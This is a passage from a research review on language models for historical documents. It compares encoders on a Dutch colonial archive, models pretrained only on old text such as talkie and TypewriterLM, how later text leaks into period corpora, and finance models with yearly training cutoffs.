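| GysBERT-v2 | 110 million | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.022 |
| XLM-R | 279 million | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.037 |
| BERTje | 109 million | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.021 |
| RobBERT | 117 million | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.030 |
| Word list, no model | – | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.34 | – |

GloBERTise, the archive-trained model, was ahead mainly in recall, since GysBERT matched its precision. GloBERTise beat mBERT on 13 of the 15 documents, so the gap doesn't come from a few unusual texts. Scores had no clear relation to a document's date. GloBERTise did best on a document from 1707 (0.72) and worst on one from 1713 (0.40), and the team suspects that differences like this come from subject matter.

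Pretraining on historical Dutch in general was not enough. GysBERT-v2 added the company's archive to GysBERT's pretraining text, about 1.2 billion more tokens in all, but did no better than GysBERT. Its makers filtered out very noisy text, which may have removed much of what would have helped. Training on many languages did help, as mBERT, whose languages include Dutch, beat both models trained only on modern Dutch. The best of three English encoders reached only 0.32.

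The claim that bigger models are not better rests mainly on XLM-R's results. XLM-R was trained with 500 graphics processors on 2.5 terabytes of text, including all the text used for mBERT, yet it scored lower than mBERT and its scores varied the most between random seeds. But XLM-R is tiny by current standards, and the team comparing the models gave each one the same five passes through the labelled data.

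Arnoult, Nijman and van Wissen (2025), in *Fine-grained Named-Entity Recognition for the East-India Company domain*, worked on the same archive and allowed up to 40 training passes. The task was to find 15 kinds of names and terms, such as ships, commodities and professions. GloBERTise performed best after 15 passes, while the general models needed 28 to 39. The five-pass limit in the event study may therefore have favoured GloBERTise, although the tasks differ.

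Size also helped in the naming task. On documents kept out of training, XLM-R's base version scored 55.1 and its large version, with 558 million parameters, scored 65.9. GloBERTise scored 66.6 with less than a quarter of the large version's parameters. Both studies support pretraining a small model on the right text, which takes much less computing to run over five million pages. Neither shows that general models stop improving as they get larger.

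### Adapting a modern model or pretraining on period text

A historian with plenty of unlabelled period text can use it to continue a modern model's pretraining or to pretrain a new model from scratch. Manjavacas and Fonteyn compared the two approaches for English. They took BERT, originally trained on about 3.3 billion tokens of modern English, and continued its pretraining on 3.9 billion words written between 1473 and 1950. They also pretrained MacBERTh, a model of the same design, from scratch on the same historical text.

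MacBERTh generally did better. It led on tagging parts of speech in letters from 1450 to 1700, distinguishing the senses of a word, predicting a hidden word, and estimating the year of a sentence, where its average error was nearly ten years smaller than the other models'. The exception was finding place names in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers. A version of BERT adapted to text from 1760 to 1900 was marginally ahead on that task, possibly because its extra training text came from the same newspaper collection as the test.

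The advantage was often small. In one test, the models judged whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. On pairs from the sixteenth century, unchanged BERT scored 87%, the adapted version 91% and MacBERTh 92%. On pairs from after 1900, all three scored 94%. In part-of-speech tagging, MacBERTh's lead was widest when the models were fine-tuned on only 50 labelled documents. Manjavacas and Fonteyn suggest that the adapted model's modern tokeniser and the modern word senses left over from its first training limited its performance.

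Najem-Meyer, Kaplan and Romanello (2025), in *Don't stop pretraining!*, found the opposite for classical scholarship. They collected 1.4 billion tokens in ancient Greek, Latin, English, French, German and Italian. Their tasks included tagging Latin and finding names in commentaries on classical texts. These are average F1 scores:

| Model | Text used | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, unchanged | none | 0.879 |
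| XLM-R, adapted | 1.4 billion tokens | 0.894 |
| XLM-R, adapted | 300 million tokens | 0.895 |
| From scratch, XLM-R's tokeniser | 1.4 billion tokens | 0.835 |
| From scratch, new tokeniser of the same size | 1.4 billion tokens | 0.761 |
| From scratch, XLM-R's tokeniser | 300 million tokens | 0.614 |

With a fifth of the text, adapting an existing model worked nearly as well, but the performance of models pretrained from scratch fell sharply. The new tokeniser, fitted to the field, made the drop worse. It needed fewer pieces per word, but it used almost all of its 250,000 pieces, so each occurred about 1,700 times on average. With XLM-R's own tokeniser, each piece in use occurred about 6,100 times, which gave the model more examples of each to learn from.

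The amount of training text probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. BERT's modern corpus was no bigger than the historical one, so starting from BERT helped little. According to Najem-Meyer and colleagues, XLM-R was trained on about 250 billion words, well over a hundred times the size of the classics corpus, in languages that included Latin. Starting from XLM-R therefore preserved far more knowledge than a model could learn from the classics corpus.

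GloBERTise complicates this account, because it was pretrained from scratch on only 6 gigabytes of text and was still the best model for the Dutch archive. That text was the same archive it later labeled, including the transcription errors. Neither study of the archive continued pretraining mBERT or XLM-R on it, so a multilingual model trained that way might match GloBERTise.

The supply of old text varies by language. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, close to the size of MacBERTh's corpus. For Latin, developers usually mix centuries to collect enough text, as Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov note in *The Latin Language Evolved Over Time*. A model trained on such a mixture doesn't represent the Latin of any particular period.

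Modernizing the spelling of an old text can also improve results without any change to the model. *Part-of-Speech Tagging for Historical English* (2016) cites a 2007 experiment in which using software to convert Early Modern English to modern spelling raised the accuracy of a tagger built for modern English by about 3%. Words whose meanings have shifted will still mislead the model, because modern spelling doesn't reveal the older meaning.

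### Writing as the past did

Some historians want a model to write prose in the style of an earlier period, for example to simulate how readers in 1910 might have answered a question. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tests whether a modern model can do this without introducing later ideas or style.

One experiment had models continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. GPT-4o's prompt included the publication date, an instruction to keep the style, and either one or 20 period passages. The comparison model was GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model pretrained only on books from 1880 to 1914. The judge was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a passage was published.

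The judge's dates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century. The team compared each model's spread of estimated dates with that of the genuine continuations by Jensen–Shannon divergence:

| Source of the continuations | Divergence from genuine text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one period passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 period passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

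Adding examples to the prompt didn't help, while fine-tuning a smaller commercial model matched the period as closely as pretraining on text from that period. But the judge only estimates dates, probably from coarse features of style, so it could date a passage to the right period even if the passage contained a later idea.

Underwood and colleagues therefore turned to human readers and harder material. They chose 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopaedia entry on beri-beri, which writers then often blamed on a fungus but doctors now know is a vitamin deficiency. Another, from 1913, imagined a colourful sunrise on the moon. The team wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned five copies of GPT-4o mini, each on four-fifths of the pairs, so that a copy that hadn't trained on a question could answer it.

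Three expert readers first judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from GPT-4o mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned copies. The readers found the task difficult and agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.554). It was also unclear how good 80% was, because nobody had rated the genuine passages.

A second test solved that problem by showing new expert readers four unlabelled answers to the same question and asking them to pick the genuine one. They chose the genuine passage 83 times out of 149 (56%), the fine-tuned model's answer 45 times (30%), GPT-4o's 15 times (10%) and GPT-4o mini's 6 times (4%). Random guessing would give each about 25%. Readers mistook the fine-tuned model's answer for the genuine one fairly often, but they chose the real text nearly twice as often.

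Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliably simulating the past may require pretraining on period prose, even though GPT-1914 was much less coherent than the commercial models. The imputed cost of pretraining GPT-1914 was $1,440, compared with $29.50 for fine-tuning on roughly 200 passages. The researchers tried only simple prompts on models from 2024, so a current model might do better.

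Pretraining only on period prose keeps out later ideas, but it does not produce a fair sample of past opinion. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that such models reflect the texts that survive, which are biased by literacy, genre and preservation. For example, a model trained on books from 1910 represents people who published books, not the whole population.

### Current large models on old documents

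The encoders in the Dutch studies are far smaller than the models historians now use for everyday work. In January 2025, the historian Benjamin Breen reported that commercial models could transcribe and translate sixteenth-century Italian handwriting and Mexican medical recipes from the 1770s (cited in Willison, 2025).

In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) describes using GPT-6 Astra to identify, apparently for the first time, the French alchemical text from which Isaac Newton had freely translated a passage into Latin. Breen also had the model analyse a supposedly coded book by the Elizabethan occultist John Dee, dictated by Dee's associate Edward Kelley. The analysis found that the book consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables, which become more repetitive after a particular date in Dee's diary. Breen also used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on seventeenth-century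 letters, and thinks that historians could make many advances with these models, which was not true a year earlier.

A historian picked these cases and gave no count of failures, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Breen also explains that such problems suit the models because the sources are online, the work draws on several languages or on code, and a person can check the answer. For example, a match between Newton's Latin and a French original is easy to confirm once it has been found.

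In the Dutch task, by contrast, the model has to mark every relevant word on every page according to one project's definitions, and nobody will check most of the results. *ROBE* evaluates a large model on a harder version of this task, with 70 labels for kinds of event. Verkijk and Vossen prompted GPT-5.1 with and without worked examples, and fine-tuned GloBERTise on 280 labelled pages. They tested both models on 18 pages from three other documents.

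| Method | F1, all events | F1, movement | F1, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples (two runs) | 0.05–0.06 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.12–0.17 |
| GPT-5.1, with examples (two runs) | 0.04 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.08–0.10 |
| GloBERTise, fine-tuned once | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Eight GloBERTise models, each for a group of events | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

The overall scores are low partly because a prediction had to match both the exact label and its position in a multi-word mention. The scoring for movement and violence is more lenient and accepts any label in the same group, but GPT-5.1 still did badly on movement. On violence it did about as well as the fine-tuned models, but that result is based on only 73 tokens. The comparison is imperfect because *ROBE* describes GPT-5.1's figures as macro averages and the other models' as micro averages, which weight the event types differently.

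The labels were also debatable. At least four annotators marked each test document, and a majority vote settled only 47% of the decisions. Participants in two workshops judged 75% and 79% of the predictions from a simplified version of the eight-model system to be useful, well above its measured precision of 0.38. A tool with a low F1 on this task can therefore still be helpful.

GPT-5.1's result doesn't contradict Breen's. GPT-5.1 did not have 280 pages from which to learn the project's definitions, so its low score reflects missing labels as well as unfamiliar Dutch. A model could well translate a page correctly and still label different nouns as events than the annotators did. GPT-5.1 is also older than the models Breen used, and neither source tests GPT-6 Astra on the Dutch labels.

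A model that reads a document well enough to summarise it may still extract biased figures from it. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested six large models on 702 archival climate records. The models overestimated how warm the past had been, and the size of their bias changed with the century. Models that were better calibrated overall did not necessarily drift less between centuries. Someone using a model's readings to plot temperatures over 400 years could mistake this drift for a change in climate.

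Pretraining on old text did not solve the problem in that study. Predictions from three historical encoders had correlations of −0.02, 0.07 and 0.26 with the true index on test records, while a simple method based on word frequencies reached 0.32.

### Choosing a method and testing it on a small sample

A current large model is the sensible first choice for transcribing, translating or searching for a source, because it needs no training and a historian can check the output against the page. Labelling a whole archive by a project's own scheme is more likely to need fine-tuning, though a small number of labelled examples may be enough. In *Multilingual Event Extraction from Historical Newspaper Adverts*, Borenstein, da Silva Perez and Augenstein (2023) got good results on old newspaper advertisements with existing modern models and little labelled data. They also found that machine translation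 was often the best way to reuse examples from another language.

If fine-tuning an existing model doesn't work well enough, continued pretraining on a few hundred million tokens is worth trying next. Pretraining from scratch makes sense when the archive is large and uniform, as the Dutch one is, or when billions of words of period text exist and the starting model is weak. It also makes sense for simulating past writers, because the historian then needs to keep modern ideas out of the model.

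A small labelled sample can answer most of these questions, provided whole documents are held out for testing. Arnoult and colleagues first validated their models on passages from the same documents as the training text, and the large version of XLM-R scored 84.2 and GloBERTise 82.2. On new documents, they scored 65.9 and 66.6. The new documents also contained a different mix of entities, which may explain part of the drop, but relying on a random split of passages would still have overstated performance and led to choosing XLM-R.

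The documents should cover the period and kinds of writing in the archive. At least two people should label some of the same pages, because their disagreement limits how well any model can score. In the Dutch event study, pairs of historians agreed 71% of the time on four documents and 84% on the rest. Unpublished pages are best, since a large model may have been trained on a printed edition and may reproduce it from memory.

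The sample can be smaller if every method runs on the same documents and the comparison is made document by document. The published scores from the Dutch event study show why:

```
15 documents, scores averaged over five seeds

GloBERTise F1:           mean 0.56     standard deviation between documents 0.078
GloBERTise minus mBERT:  mean 0.063    standard deviation between documents 0.043

standard error of the mean difference with 5 documents = 0.043 / √5 ≈ 0.019
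```

Some documents are hard for both models, and subtracting the two scores on each document removes much of that variation. With only five test documents, a gap of 0.063 would be a little over three standard errors, so a test would usually detect it. A gap of 0.02 would usually be missed, and changing the random seed alone can shift a score by that much. Fine-tuned models therefore need to be trained with several seeds, and prompted models need to be run several times. GPT-5.1's scores changed between runs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

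The test should include a word list as a baseline. In *ROBE*, the list's F1 of 0.23 nearly matched the fine-tuned model's 0.24, and its precision was higher (0.69 against 0.29), although some of the test annotators had contributed to the list. The list might be enough for a historian who wants a few reliable examples of mutiny, but counting mutinies requires recall and knowing whether the errors are spread evenly over time.

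Evaluators should break down the results by century or decade before drawing a trend from them. It also helps to deliberately include sentences in which a word's modern sense is misleading, since these are rare in a random sample and a fluent translation can hide the mistake. For transcription, the checker should look for old spellings that the model has modernised and for letter forms too old for the document, because either error can look authentic.

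## What models trained only on old text can do with later material

Historians pretrain models only on period text to keep later ideas out, which also makes the models useful for measuring generalisation to later material. Researchers can safely test an ordinary model only on material from after its recent cutoff, because its corpus may contain copies of older tests. They can test a model whose text ends in 1930 on almost a century of later events, inventions and exam questions, none of which it can have memorised unless later text leaked into its corpus.

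*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* sets out the condition formally, following earlier work by Ludwig and colleagues:

```
measured loss = true loss on unseen text − leakage term
```

The leakage term is zero if knowing that a document is in the test set gives no information about whether it was also in the training set. A strict date filter meets this condition because it keeps all later documents out of the training set. However, the filter depends on accurate document dates, and the dates on old text are often wrong.

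A model trained only on old text also tends to be weak, because old text is scarce and comes from scans. If it fails on later material, the cause may be this general weakness rather than the gap in time, so the test needs a control.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model from the event tests, has such a control. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are in the public domain in the United States. They then trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, the web corpus.

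On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Many of the questions require knowledge that nobody had in 1930, and removing them cut the gap roughly in half. The two models were close on basic language understanding and numeracy, so talkie's weakness is mostly a lack of knowledge.

About half of the apparent deficit therefore came from questions about things too recent to appear in talkie's training text. The other half doesn't isolate the effect of the text's age either, because the remaining questions are still in modern English, and Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the mix of subjects in old books also lower talkie's scores.

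The team measured the effect of scanning errors separately by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning systems built on language models make fewer errors, but the team found that they insert modern facts into the text, so it is developing its own scanning system for old documents.

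Talkie's performance on tasks about its own period is also uneven. On the free-writing tasks in *Chronologic*, which ask for passages that could have appeared in a given historical setting, the instruction-tuned version beat GPT-4o and the other open-weight models. It did poorly at filling in blanks, a task on which recent reasoning models scored above 90%. It was only moderately good at matching the style of a named decade, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades, which would make its nineteenth-century prose sound too modern.

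Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Two later accounts of the field mention no such successor to talkie. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, and an October survey of related models lists talkie but nothing newer from the same team.

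### Writing Python without having read any

Programming tests how well talkie generalises to material later than its training text, which predates the digital computer. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that each describe a function for the model to write. The prompt also contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. They gave each model 100 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked.

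This is a generous rule. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, then

```
chance of at least one success in 100 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^100

p = 1%       63%
p = 0.1%     10%
```

so a problem that the model gets right once in a hundred tries will usually count as solved.

Even so, the historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains plenty of code. The historical models' scores rose slowly but steadily with more training computation. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small edits of a function in the prompt.

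In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward five places, and talkie had to write the decoder. It solved this by copying the encoder and changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. This is weak evidence because the encoder contains only three plus or minus signs. A model that copied the function and flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time, and talkie had 100 attempts.

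The examples in the prompt also supply the syntax, so the exercise is more like reusing a new word from the context, which the earlier finding showed an outdated model can do, than working out something new. Levine and colleagues propose harder tests of invention, such as whether a model can arrive at Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

### TypewriterLM and what its scores measure

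TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff and was trained on far less text. Luo and colleagues pretrained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, going through the corpus about 2.6 times. Almost all of the corpus, 97.7%, comes from scanned books in Harvard's library. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey in London. The researchers also built a new vocabulary of word pieces from the corpus so that it would contain nothing modern.

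They compared it with other models trained only on old text, and with GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2019) and Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, 2025). ARC is a set of multiple-choice school science questions, with an easy and a challenging version. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Random guessing gets about 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
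|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Scores rise with the cutoff year, but the historical models with later cutoffs are also larger. Talkie also trained on almost five times as much distinct text as TypewriterLM, including scientific journals and patents, which probably help with school science. The table can't separate the effect of 17 more years of text from the effects of model size and the amount and kind of text. Ranke-4B would allow a cleaner comparison because, according to *Wieszcz-XIX*, it is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs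 from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens.

Scanning errors confound the comparison with GPT-2 XL, which beat TypewriterLM on ARC-Easy with about a fifth of the parameters. GPT-2 XL was trained on text that was digital from the start. Luo and colleagues rejoined words that the scanning software had split and discarded fragments full of capitals or symbols. They did not train a second model on clean transcriptions, so the effect of the remaining errors is unknown. Because the two models nearly tied on ARC-Challenge (27.9% against 28.2%), Luo and colleagues credited TypewriterLM with some reasoning ability, but both scores are barely above guessing.

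They did measure the effect of test wording. They first removed the HellaSwag questions that needed knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 questions about activities such as cooking and fishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then rewrote these in older prose. For example, baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. This gave 2,048 questions.

| Model | Original | Timeless subjects only | Rewritten in older prose |
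|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing modern subjects changed little, unlike in talkie's tests, probably because HellaSwag asks about everyday life and not about facts. Rewriting the questions in older prose mattered much more. GPT-2 XL led TypewriterLM by 12.0 points on the timeless questions and by 1.2 points after the rewriting, and Qwen3-4B's lead fell from 30.0 points to 14.0. A change in difficulty alone can't explain this, since the modern models got worse while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 improved. However, the older prose is a modern model's imitation.

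Talkie still led TypewriterLM by 12.3 points on the rewritten questions, so wording explains little of the gap between these two models trained on old text. It does explain much of the gap between such models and modern ones.

### How later text gets into an old corpus

A date filter removes documents whose recorded date is after the cutoff. Most leaks come from documents that have the wrong date or contain text added after the cutoff.

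Libraries are one source of later text, because scanned books carry ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. Luo and colleagues removed these, along with web addresses and publishers' details. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". These traces are easy to recognise and contain few facts about the later world. Introductions and footnotes by later editors do more harm, because they discuss the old text with hindsight and in prose similar to it. Misdated serials add whole volumes of later text, and they gave TypewriterLM information about the Civil Rights Act.

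Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic sequences of words and used it to filter talkie's corpus, but some later text remained. When they asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed three laws from the New Deal, his programme of economic reform. It dated his presidency from 1933 to 1937, which covers only his first term, so the leaked text may have come from the mid-1930s. Talkie also gave some accurate details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

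Luo and colleagues' recall test found almost no leakage in talkie, so a general list of events can miss a leak that one direct question reveals. The test is also less sensitive on a base model (one without instruction tuning). Talkie's base version recalled only 2.9% of the earlier events under strict marking, compared with about a third for the tuned version, so the base version's failure to recall later events is weak evidence that its training text didn't mention them.

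The problem is worse where books have no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a Classical Chinese model on text composed before 1840, using collections that give at best a dynasty for each book. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting corpus contained little text from after 1644 but included some from the twentieth century. When given the names of the Qing emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, the model added the next one.

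For the second attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted 9,643 books by date based on their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters. Further rules deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, publishing houses or modern scholars. The final corpus has 12,262 books and 1.28 billion characters.

Liu then searched the corpus for the words that the rules delete and found almost nothing, which, as Liu points out, shows only that the rules ran. A second search, for signs of later text that the rules didn't use, found prefaces from 1841 to 1850 in 11 books, at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The four late books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, but Liu has no total for the other kinds of leak.

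Liu also tested the finished model, which has 983 million parameters, on court annals compiled after 1840 that describe events year by year. Its loss is divided by that of a modern model on the same passages, which cancels out passages that are hard for any model:

```
relative loss, events up to 1820     0.958
relative loss, events after 1840     1.326
ratio                                1.326 / 0.958 = 1.38
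```

For modern models, the same ratio is about 1.00. The old-text model's relative loss rises gradually, starting before the intended cutoff, from 0.88 for events of the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.31 for the 1850s. Liu points out that the court chronicles, which dominate the corpus's Qing dynasty text, end in 1820. In a pair of smaller models that differed only in their corpora, adding later court records lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16.

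None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the leftover text that the second search had found. Measuring a model's loss shows roughly where its corpus becomes thin, but finding a small leak requires searching the corpus for clues that the filter didn't use.

### Instruction data made only of old words

Even when a model is pretrained only on old text, the instruction tuning that lets people talk to it usually introduces modern knowledge, phrasing and ideas of what an assistant should sound like. This tuning needs examples of requests and good replies, which normally come from living annotators or modern models.

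Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples built from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and letter-writing guides. That wasn't enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so they used modern models in the next two stages. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared talkie's replies, and training favoured the ones it preferred. Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the second, they trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that using modern models shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After this process, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, like a web article.

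Luo and colleagues restricted the words of the replies instead. They write each reply from a passage published before 1914 and keep it only if it passes an automatic check:

```
accept reply y only if every word of y is in V(p) or A

V(p)   the words that occur in the source passage p
A      a short list of function words, such as "the", "this" and "thou"
```

Any number in the reply must also appear in the passage. The check allows limited changes of word form and corrections of scanning errors. If a passage reads "the baker sets the dough near the fire until it rises", the reply "the dough rises near the fire" would pass. The reply "Warmth helps the yeast ferment" would fail because "warmth", "yeast" and "ferment" are not in the passage.

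They used this check to make two sets. The smaller has about 1,000 replies, for which Claude Opus wrote the questions and people checked them for later knowledge. For the larger, they trained TypewriterLM to write a question for a given reply, then used a language model to filter the results down to 287,860 pairs. The replies can't contain a name or term that the period source lacks, but modern judgement still enters through the choice of which pairs to keep, and old words can combine to express a newer idea.

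The restriction seems to hurt performance somewhat. GPT-1900's developer had tuned it on replies that modern models wrote freely. On 376 requests that a historical model could plausibly answer, an automatic judge preferred TypewriterLM to GPT-1900 46.5% of the time when TypewriterLM was tuned on the small set and 42.0% when it was tuned on the large one. Luo and colleagues call this competitive. The first figure doesn't differ significantly from an even split, but the second does, and GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters as TypewriterLM. On a test of following precise instructions, such as length limits, neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900.

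### One cutoff for every year

Finance researchers want strict cutoffs for a practical reason. They often test a trading method on past news, and a model that has read about the 2008 crash may seem to foresee it. To keep out this hindsight, which they call lookahead bias, several teams have trained families of models with one cutoff per year. HellaSwag scores for the 2024 version of each family give a rough idea of their ability:

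| Family | Parameters | Training text | Cutoffs | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 70 billion tokens | 1999–2024 | 43.9% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens per model | 2013–2024 | 53.2% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens, in date order | 2013–2024 | 72.2% |

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PIT-4B, concludes that a strict cutoff reduces performance very little. The evidence only partly supports this. Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has no such limit, is not far ahead of PIT-4B on HellaSwag, at 76.0%. But it scores 81.8% on ARC-Easy to PIT-4B's 54.4%, and its average over seven tests is 11 points higher.

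The cutoff date seems to matter less than the scale of training. In *DatedGPT*, average scores over seven tests ranged only from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024 model. The models still contain little information about what came after their cutoffs. When asked about Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025, the 2024 model made up an answer.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* tests the instruction-tuned ChronoGPT models for leakage by giving each one a list of three US presidents and asking for the next. No version named the right winner of an election after its cutoff, though the 1999 version answered "Obama" for the 2020 election, probably by copying a name from the list. This is some evidence against leakage, but it is limited because the models often fail on elections that they should know. They correctly answered 67 of 83 questions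 about elections before their cutoffs, and every version from 2015 onwards gave George W. Bush for the 2008 election, which Barack Obama won.

### Did the model of the matching year do best?

In the first ChronoGPT study, the version whose cutoff matched the test period was the best at interpreting financial news. Two later studies reached opposite conclusions when they compared, for each year, a model trained only on text up to the end of the previous year with the latest model, which was also trained on later text.

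The DatedGPT team had each model classify 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, then related the answers to the next day's returns. The first two columns of figures give the change in return, in hundredths of a percentage point, for a one-standard-deviation change in the model's signal. The Sharpe ratio is the average return of a portfolio built on the answers, divided by its volatility.

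| Model | Signal, previous-year model | Signal, 2024 model | Sharpe, previous-year model | Sharpe, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

The model with hindsight did better almost throughout, as one would expect if it remembered what happened. The team also estimated a separate premium for hindsight with a regression of returns r on the two models' signals:

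```
r = β1 × s(previous year) + β2 × [ s(2024) − s(previous year) ]
  = (β1 − β2) × s(previous year) + β2 × s(2024)
```

For the instruction-tuned DatedGPT, the β2 term was 26.4 hundredths of a point and highly significant. β2 is the weight on the 2024 model's signal when the older model's signal is held fixed. A positive β2 does not by itself show hindsight, because a second imperfect reading of the same headline would get a positive weight even with no knowledge of the future. A second model with the previous year's cutoff and a different random seed would serve as a control. The simple difference between the two models, 4.7 hundredths of a point, is a safer guide to the size of the bias, but even that may include some general improvement, since DatedGPT's HellaSwag score rose from 47.4% to 53.6% between the 2013 and 2024 models.

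Kelly and colleagues fitted a portfolio to the list of numbers that a model computes for each article, and tested it on news from 2014 to May 2020. The fair models did about as well as the final one. The fine-tuned fair version earned 11.3% a year more than the returns of its counterpart with hindsight could explain (standard error 3.7 points). The counterpart earned 4.5% a year more than the fair version's returns could explain (standard error 2.4 points). They suggest that later text changes the numbers without making them more useful for predicting returns.

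Hindsight thus helped the PIT-4B family in one study and hurt it in the other. In the first study, the models judged each headline, so a remembered outcome could directly influence the answer, while the second study used a portfolio fitted to past returns. Model size made a larger and more consistent difference in the second study, with Sharpe ratios of about 0.7 for the base ChronoGPT and between 1.0 and 1.5 for the PIT-4B versions.

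The matching-year advantage shrank in the later ChronoGPT work, perhaps because every version learned to follow instructions from the same set of about 425,000 old examples. The set included only examples that GPT-4.1 had classified with full confidence as using no knowledge from after 1999. The last stage of training for the 2024 model therefore used only material about 25 years out of date.

Researchers could test that explanation with DatedGPT's instruction data. The data contain about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year, built from that year's web pages with a word restriction like TypewriterLM's. Tuning the 2024 versions of the other two families on the 2024 pairs raised ChronoGPT's average test score from 35.6 to 36.8 and PIT-4B's from 40.3 to 44.0. A direct test would tune every yearly model once on its own year's pairs and once on the shared old set, then compare them on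 news from each year. The published comparison covers only the previous-year and 2024 models, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

A search component can also introduce hindsight. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) notes that earlier systems for searching earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, build on general encoders with no stated training cutoffs. A language model with a strict cutoff would then receive documents chosen by a system that may have been trained on later text. The paper proposes giving the search component a cutoff too, using encoders trained on the calls, with cutoffs for every year from 2010 to 2024.
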